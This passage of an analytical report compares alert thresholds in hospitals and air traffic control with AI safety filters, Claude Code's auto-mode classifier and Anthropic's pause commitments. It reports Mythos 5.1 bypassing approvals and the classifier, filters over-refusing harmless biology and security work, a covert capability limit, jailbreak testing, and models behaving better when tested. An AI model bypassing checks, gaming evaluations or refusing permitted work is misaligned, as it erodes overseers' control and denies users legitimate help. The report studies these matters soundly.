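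Clinicians were much more selective with a rarer alert, which warned against prescribing common anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients who process these drugs slowly because of their genes. According to figures in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, they accepted 40% of alerts when the patient had already had such a drug and 96% when the patient hadn't. Yearly acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, so response doesn't have to decline with time, though there were only 2,361 of these alerts in those five years.

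Clinicians can still be wrong when they decide to override an alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined warnings about dangerous drug combinations from a system that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of the warnings. Of 496 overrides by those who overrode most often, 68% were appropriate, and the rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

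Staff also give sensible reasons for dismissing sepsis alerts. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they dismissed alerts when they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, weren't on the patient's main care team, or were doing urgent work that the alert interrupted. Better training wouldn't help much in these cases, because the alert is reaching people who don't need it.

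Staff can also keep responding to sepsis alerts when the alerts are rare. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a different model, COMPOSER, which produced an average of 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Nurses closed only 5.9% without acknowledging them, and that rate held steady for five months. The study estimated that deaths among sepsis patients fell from an expected 11.4% (uncertainty range 9.8% to 13.0%) to 9.5%. However, clicking to acknowledge an alert doesn't prove that a nurse acted on it.

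### What experiments show about false alarms

Hospitals differ in many ways besides their false alarm rates, so experiments give clearer evidence of cause. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a task similar to flying while an alert system warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. When the researchers changed the alert threshold so that false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with the alerts less and did better at the flying task, because they had shifted their attention to it, where it was more useful.

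The drop in compliance matters for where to set the threshold of a soft stop. The share of harmful cases that staff act on is

```
share acted on = detection rate × share of real alerts that staff answer
```

Suppose a hospital's alerts catch 60% of sepsis cases and staff respond to 90% of those alerts, so they act on 54% of cases. If a lower threshold lets the alerts catch 80% of cases, but the extra false alarms cut the response rate to 50%, staff act on only 40%. The cost rule in the first section counts each false alarm separately and leaves out this effect. When false alarms reduce response, the best threshold for a soft stop may therefore be higher than the rule gives.

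### Air traffic controllers keep responding

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that had warned working controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. The researchers concluded that the alert software didn't need substantial changes.

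One likely explanation is that more than half of these alerts were real, compared with about one in eight at Michigan. Controllers could also often judge a conflict for themselves because they were already watching the aircraft, and they frequently changed a flight path before the alert sounded. A nurse can't see sepsis developing in the same way, and may need a blood test and several hours to find out whether an alert was right.

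The study gives some support to this second explanation. When a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to warn them but complied less with its alerts. Their good record may therefore be due more to their own view of the traffic than to any resistance to false alarms.

Air traffic control can also have far more false alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at centres handling aircraft en route were nuisance alerts. In West African airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). People who respond well when half the alerts are real might not when fewer than 1 in 100 are.

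### Boston Medical Center cuts its cardiac alarms

Boston Medical Center tried to reduce alarm fatigue by changing the alarms on its heart monitors. In its pilot unit, which had 28 monitored patients, an alarm sounded about every seven seconds. According to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014), the hospital silenced alarms that clinicians considered unimportant and required staff to respond to all the important ones.

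The hospital also changed the reset rule. Some heart-rate alarms had been stopping by themselves, so nurses could learn to wait them out. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reported that the hospital reclassified these as "crisis" alarms, which a nurse had to view and act on each time. Overall, the hospital loosened the trigger for minor events and tightened it for serious ones.

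| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Audible alarms a day | 12,546 | 1,424 |
| Audible alarms a week | 87,823 | 9,967 |
| Noise level | 90 decibels | 72 decibels |
| Nurses who found the noise acceptable | 0% | 64% |

Alarms fell by 89%, to about one a minute. Nurses said they felt less tired at the end of their shifts, and the hospital recorded no incidents involving cardiac alarms after the change.

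The fall in alarms is too large to be a coincidence, but the evidence on safety is weaker. Serious incidents are so rare that a unit of 28 patients might go a long time without one, even if its monitoring had become somewhat less safe. Incident reports also depend on someone noticing that an alarm should have sounded. The published results don't show whether nurses reached patients in danger any faster, which was the main reason to reduce alarms.

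The pilot also had no comparison unit, and the hospital trained its staff while it changed the settings, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much each change contributed. The hospital later made similar changes in all 10 of its medical-surgical units. Introducing them in a random order and timing the response to serious alarms in each unit before and after would have given much better evidence.

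## Safety filters and permission prompts in deployed language models

Companies that offer large language models often run a second program, called a classifier, that scores each exchange for signs of misuse. A score above a set threshold triggers a hard stop. Coding agents, which run commands on a user's computer, have also relied on a soft stop, a prompt asking the user to approve each command. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relaxed several of its filters and replaced most of these prompts with a classifier.

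### What a filter does and who pays for its mistakes

A classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer as it appears, or both. It can then trigger one of several actions.

- The system refuses the request or cuts off the answer partway through.
- An agent stops work. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher with a deadline describes leaving the company's coding agent, Codex, to work through the night, only for it to stop with a warning about biological research.
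- A weaker model answers instead. Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable widely available model, hands blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.
- The company suspends the account. Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 whose work resembled bioweapons research, although it didn't know whether they meant any harm, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

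When a filter wrongly blocks a request, most of the harm is to the user, though the company also loses if the user leaves. If the filter misses someone building a weapon, the harm is mainly to people other than the user and the company.

Switching to a weaker model makes a false block less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. By the rule in the first section, that justifies a lower threshold. But a false block still does some harm. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports coding test scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1, which has the full filters, and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model that has looser filters and is open only to vetted users.

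### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains its filters on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which the company calls a constitution. For chemistry, the list permits explaining household chemicals and forbids help with obtaining restricted ones.

An early version of the filter described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) was far too strict, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. A filter built with the new method to cover the same dangers refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer of the recorded attacks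 than the early version did. This comparison favours the new filter because the attacks were aimed at the early one, but such a large fall in false blocks is hard to explain unless the filter had become more accurate.

A narrower filter, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it increased the share of attacks refused from 14% to over 95%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter's successor, which refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial.

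At 10 million queries a day, these rates would produce roughly the following numbers of blocks, nearly all of them false.

| Filter | Share refused | Refusals a day |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 44% | 4,400,000 |
| Improved version, same dangers | 1.74% | 174,000 |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| 2026 version | 0.05% | 5,000 |

The last improvement is smaller than the 0.38% figure suggests. That figure represents only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. In their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues put the previous design's refusal rate at 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third.

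Suppose 10 of the 10 million queries are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the 2026 filter catches them all. Then 1 in 500 blocks stops a real attempt, and the filter is worth having if a miss is more than 499 times as bad as a false block. That condition is easily met when a false block means rephrasing a question and a miss might help someone make a chemical weapon.

However, the average doesn't show how unevenly the false blocks fall across topics. If 1 query in 1,000 concerns advanced biology or chemistry, and all the false blocks land on those queries, the filter stops about half of them. That can make the model useless to a chemist, even though most users never notice the blocks. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

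### Why the 2026 filter is cheaper to run

The computing power that the earlier filter used gave Anthropic a reason to weaken it, even if it never made a mistake. The 2026 version uses much less because it works in two stages.

1. A very small classifier, called a probe, checks every exchange. It reads numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it adds almost no work.
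2. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

A false alarm from the probe uses a little computing time and doesn't block anyone, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low. The new system adds 3.5% as much computation as the previous design did. If that design added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, the new one adds about 0.8%. OpenAI also uses two stages, starting with a filter that looks for dangerous topics.

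Anthropic also paid people to attack the new filter, which gives some evidence about misses that ordinary traffic can't provide. The attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous design. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new filter is therefore probably stronger, but the evidence is weak because it rests on a single discovery.

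### Blocked biologists and security researchers

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that deliberately blocked some probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin was much larger than for any earlier model, and the filters blocked nearly all biology requests. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, SC Media reported. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code set off the filter.

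The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, guessed that the filters fired on about 5% of a typical user's queries. He defended them anyway, arguing that the realistic alternative was to use the weaker model all the time. Anthropic likewise says that waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a good argument if the company would never have released Fable with looser filters, but it doesn't show that the margin had to be so wide.

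Anthropic then changed the filters several times.

| Change in 2026 | Effect on blocks | Weaker or more accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| New cybersecurity filter, 30 June | More false blocks in routine coding | Stricter |
| New biology filter, 7 August | About 85% fewer | Probably more accurate, with a smaller safety margin |
| Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | About 60% fewer | Partly weaker, because it permits more |
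| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% fewer in cybersecurity, 40% fewer in biology | Equally robust, according to Anthropic |

Anthropic tightened the filter in June after a weakness in it led the US government to intervene, though the weakness had caused no known harm. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and on 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the extra false blocks probably added little safety.

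The August change looks more like a gain in accuracy. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it rewrote the filter's rules to describe permitted harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. Questions about lab results or school biology now usually get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. The announcement doesn't give the filter's miss rates before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from better accuracy and how much from the smaller margin.

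With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed what it counts as a false positive. The company now lets the public use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, but not to write exploits for them. Some of the 60% fall comes from that decision, not from any improvement in the classifier. The system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's report on the model's testing and safeguards, says that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and that Fable 5.1's filters still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

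A real gain in accuracy would reduce both false refusals and missed threats. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a small outside test in which models screened 100 harmless biological sequences and 100 that stood in for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 did better on both counts, declining 18 and 71. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of either, so it made no false refusals but missed every toxin stand-in.

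### Anthropic withdraws a hidden filter

Fable 5 also launched with limits on its use for AI research that took effect without notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers called the limits "secret sabotage" and that the company walked the policy back by 10 June.

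This trigger affected few requests, so the number of false stops can't explain why it lasted about a day. Users objected that they couldn't tell whether a poor answer was the best the model could do. Someone who doesn't know a filter has fired can't appeal, rephrase the question or switch to another model, so every false positive goes uncorrected.

### Vetted access

Anthropic also exempts some users from filters that still stop everyone else. This can be consistent with blocking requests only when the expected harm of answering exceeds that of refusing, because attackers are rarer in some groups than in others. Suppose that helping an attacker is 10,000 times as bad as blocking an honest user, so the filter should block a request if the chance of harm is above about 0.01%. The filter should then block members of the public who ask for a working exploit if 1 in 1,000 of them are attackers,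 but let verified security testers continue if only 1 in 100,000 of them are.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
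| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

Applicants must prove their identity, and most must let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse. Some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level. This exemption is easier to defend than the one Meta gave its Chinese advertising agencies, because it depends on evidence about the user and can be narrow. However, a criminal who steals a verified account also gets the looser filters.

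The scheme also shifts part of the burden of false blocks onto applicants. An independent researcher can't get Red Team access, however skilled, and a small testing firm may need certified staff, a year of registration and a recent client reference.

### Why users approve 93% of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users approved 93% of these prompts and warns that users stop paying close attention. The approval rate had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

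Careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge. As with drug alerts in hospitals, a better test of care than the approval rate is whether people treat dangerous cases differently.

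Anthropic ran that test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Users reject 3% of ordinary prompts, so the testers were paying some attention. The rejection rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

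The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the 13.6% may be too low. Their decline over a session is harder to dismiss and resembles alert fatigue in hospitals.

A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and the rule was usually broad enough to allow nearly any command.

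### The classifier that replaced the prompts

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since users can review and undo the edits. A quick filter checks other actions and errs towards blocking them. If it flags an action, a slower second stage assesses whether the user authorised it. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

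When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user. Under these rules, a false positive usually leads to one retry instead of ending hours of work.

Anthropic measured the errors of each stage before release.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
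|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage loosens the trigger. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, then over a million actions the second stage avoids about 81,000 false blocks but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. This is worthwhile unless missing a dangerous action is more than about 7,800 times as bad as having to retry after a false block. A miss is almost never that bad for a hobby project, but it could be for a company's main database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

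The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from just 52 real cases. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, auto mode missed 81%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Those cases were much harder than ordinary work, but the result suggests that the classifier is weak at deciding what a vague instruction permits. Anthropic found the same problem in its own misses, where the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

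In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so keeping the permission prompts as well would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

For most users, auto mode is a stronger trigger than the prompts it replaced, and for those who had turned the prompts off, it restores a trigger. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be weaker for someone who read every command carefully. The company had a commercial reason to make the switch, since business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and it designed the experiment that supports the switch. But unlike Michigan or California, it measured what the old trigger was catching before removing it.

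Unlike fraud holds and sepsis alerts, auto mode also has to restrain a system that can look for a way round it. Anthropic reported that in testing, Mythos 5.1 still sometimes bypassed both approvals and the auto mode classifier.

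## AI developers' promises to pause at dangerous capability levels

A safety filter stops one request at a time. Some AI developers have also promised to hold back an entire model if it becomes dangerous before they can protect it from misuse or theft. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023 and withdrew most of it in February 2026.

### How an if-then commitment works

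In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, it will delay training or release until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would first have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help.

Developers rely on people, not software, to carry out this promise. The signal is a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. The threshold is usually a written description rather than a number. Employees run the tests and interpret the results, and executives decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. If they decide it has, the delay hurts their own company. U.S. Bank's managers had a similar conflict of interest, but their software raised alerts automatically.

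Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for a good tripwire.

- A model with the capability, if widely released without special safeguards, would plausibly add to the dangers society already faces.
- Reducing the danger could require safeguards that are expensive or take long preparation. If a cheap fix exists, the developer should simply apply it.
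- The possible damage is very high, with a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run in practice.
- Models might have the capability fairly soon.

In a limit eval for biological weapons, an amateur would try, with the model's help, to complete a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. If the amateur succeeds, no practical test could then rule out the danger, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as if the model may well be dangerous. Easier tests, such as biology questions, are informative mainly when a model fails them. In 2024 developers relied on easy tests and vague thresholds, which Karnofsky considered practical only because models were still doing badly on the tests.

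### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, traces an exception for competitors' conduct through every version of the policy.

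| Version | Promise | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Don't train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
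| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay a model only in two competitive situations |

The second version of Anthropic's policy greatly widened the exception. Few developers will ever be on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, but in a close race, a competitor with weaker safeguards may well be about to pass the same capability threshold. Anthropic did promise that if it used the exception, it would press the US government to regulate the danger.

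In 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety margin. The company argued that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that the three-month interval had led to rushed testing. These are good reasons, but the changes left more to the company's judgement.

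### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for some of its models. The safeguards included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection against model theft. Anthropic activated them as a precaution, without being certain that any model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them.

The tripwire therefore worked, in the sense that the company accepted a real burden because of a rule it had written two years earlier. It had the safeguards ready, so it never had to pause. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better filters.

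The same month, Anthropic narrowed the new level's requirements just as it had to meet them. The company no longer had to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders or by employees working for a foreign state. It argued, perhaps correctly, that criminals were more likely to get round the filters than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway.

The filters also had a weakness that nobody noticed for a long time, which shows that even a safeguard added on time needs continued checking. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifier coverage and revised its earlier assessment of the danger from chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog.

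### What remains of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the industry should do. The strictest safeguards, including protection against theft by the most capable states, became industry recommendations. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had.

It still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

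1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

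Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic worries most about this case and describes it as likely enough to prepare for. It might still choose to pause in such a race, but it hasn't promised to.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the general promise. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to protect the company's public mission, request outside reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

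Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated research, which shows how hard it is to define such a danger in measurable terms. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which multiplies their effective computing power by 9. Doubling the rate would fit two years of that progress into one, multiplying effective computing power by 9 × 9 = 81.

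Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, and that the tools bring it back to 9. The tools have doubled the rate (9 is 3 squared), but under version 3.4 the model has not crossed the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend may continue without speeding up. But a developer could depend on AI for half of its progress before its model crossed the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

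### Were the test results too ambiguous?

Anthropic gave three main reasons for dropping the pause. One was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a dangerous capability level. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

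Suppose researchers give 75 novices a model and 75 others only a search engine. If the model doubles the chance of completing a dangerous procedure from 5% to 10%, the trial would find a statistically significant difference less than a quarter of the time.

But developers can still act on an unclear result. Under version 2, Anthropic had to show that a model was far from the threshold, so doubt counted in favor of more safeguards, and in May 2025 the company added safeguards on that basis. Amsterdam similarly gave up its welfare model after unclear pilot results. Ambiguity better explains why Anthropic couldn't use its thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act, as it had hoped.

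The same difficulty had appeared with automated research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold, the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher. It admitted that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and that doing so relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, when it could barely tell whether its models had crossed that threshold, the company removed it in version 3.0 and kept only a higher one. It hadn't stopped examining the danger, and had already begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

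### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic mainly argued that a careful developer that stops alone lets careless ones set the pace of development, and loses its ability to do safety research and influence others. Whether this is true depends on how much risk the careful developer adds and how much its stopping changes what the others do.

Suppose three developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the total falls from three points to two. The pause increases the total risk only if it causes the other two developers' risk to rise by more than half a point each. If the developer that pauses is more careful and was adding only 0.2 points, a rise of more than 0.1 points each is enough.

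The argument is therefore strongest for a developer whose models are much safer than its competitors'. But Anthropic's old policy required a pause only when its own model was dangerous and lacked adequate safeguards, which is when its share of the risk would be hardest to dismiss. That share could still be small if competitors had equally capable models with even weaker safeguards, though Anthropic would need to show this. The company now requires its board and the trust to approve a risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

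Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest standards by itself. It cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which found that no company could currently protect a model from the most capable states without help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until it met such a standard might have meant pausing indefinitely. That is a reason to change the standard or lobby for help, but some shorter pauses might still be useful.

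### The incentive not to declare a threshold

The remaining reason was that the old policy discouraged honesty. If declaring that a model had reached a dangerous capability level could force a company to pause, its staff had a reason to conclude that the model was still below that level.

The cost rule in the first section changes slightly here, because a pause costs money even when the danger is real. A pause is worthwhile when it costs less than the probability of danger multiplied by the damage the pause would prevent. Suppose a pause costs the company $2 billion and a dangerous model would do $20 billion of damage. Society should want the pause if the chance of danger is above 10%. If the company would bear only $4 billion of the damage, it would gain from pausing only if the chance is above 50%. Between 10% and 50%, its executives would have a financial reason to find that the model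 hadn't reached the dangerous capability level.

This worry is realistic, since U.S. Bank ended its below-threshold tests when they kept finding work it lacked the resources to do. Removing the pause gives a developer less reason to hide danger, because admitting it has milder consequences, but it also removes much of the benefit of admitting it. Another remedy would be to give the decision to someone who has nothing to lose from a pause. Anthropic has done this only partly, because its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, still normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

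### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted that people could easily have believed Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he said he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally. He had hoped that voluntary commitments would lead to regulation. He had also written earlier that they could contain "escape clauses" in case less careful developers pulled ahead. By 2026 he thought there was too little political support for slowing AI down.

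In the comments, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the terms whenever it likes. Another critic said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. A third objected that Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a large financial interest in the company's success.

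The written exception supports Karnofsky's position, at least from 2024. But Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using that exception, and did so before any competitor had forced it to choose. The critics are therefore right that the promise was weaker than it looked, mainly because the company bound by it could also amend it.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but later accepted it with reservations. They compared three options: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and using its exception, or dropping it openly. The second would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred the third because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

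They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that only employees use, and a published list of safety goals. Anthropic has met some of those goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October 2026 it completed a system for finding weaknesses in its filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. However, the company sets the goals itself and judges whether it has met them.

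Their main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments because it would have cost the company money. A report in which the company admits a high risk and then justifies the release would attract less attention. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adopting the new reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic likewise asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

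### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and their 2025 versions also allowed exceptions based on what competitors did. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind set looser terms in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, saying that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

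If every developer may relax its safeguards once a competitor does, a single careless company can release all the others from their promises. The clauses can then cause the race they were meant to address. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger by requiring its safeguards to stay stronger than the competitor's, but OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

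Without a general promise to pause, much depends on whether Anthropic's risk reports would reveal a serious danger. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

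In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the low rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

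That last doubt is the most serious for a tripwire. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and the tests wrongly flag 10% of safe models. If the tests catch 95% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.3%. If they catch only half, a clean result lowers it to about 3%, so the company learns little. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, noting that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

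The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For a later assessment, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the assessment.

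METR also agreed that the risk from automated research was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with unusual access, METR couldn't settle the question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so outsiders can't yet audit such claims as they might audit accounts.

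### Anthropic pauses anyway

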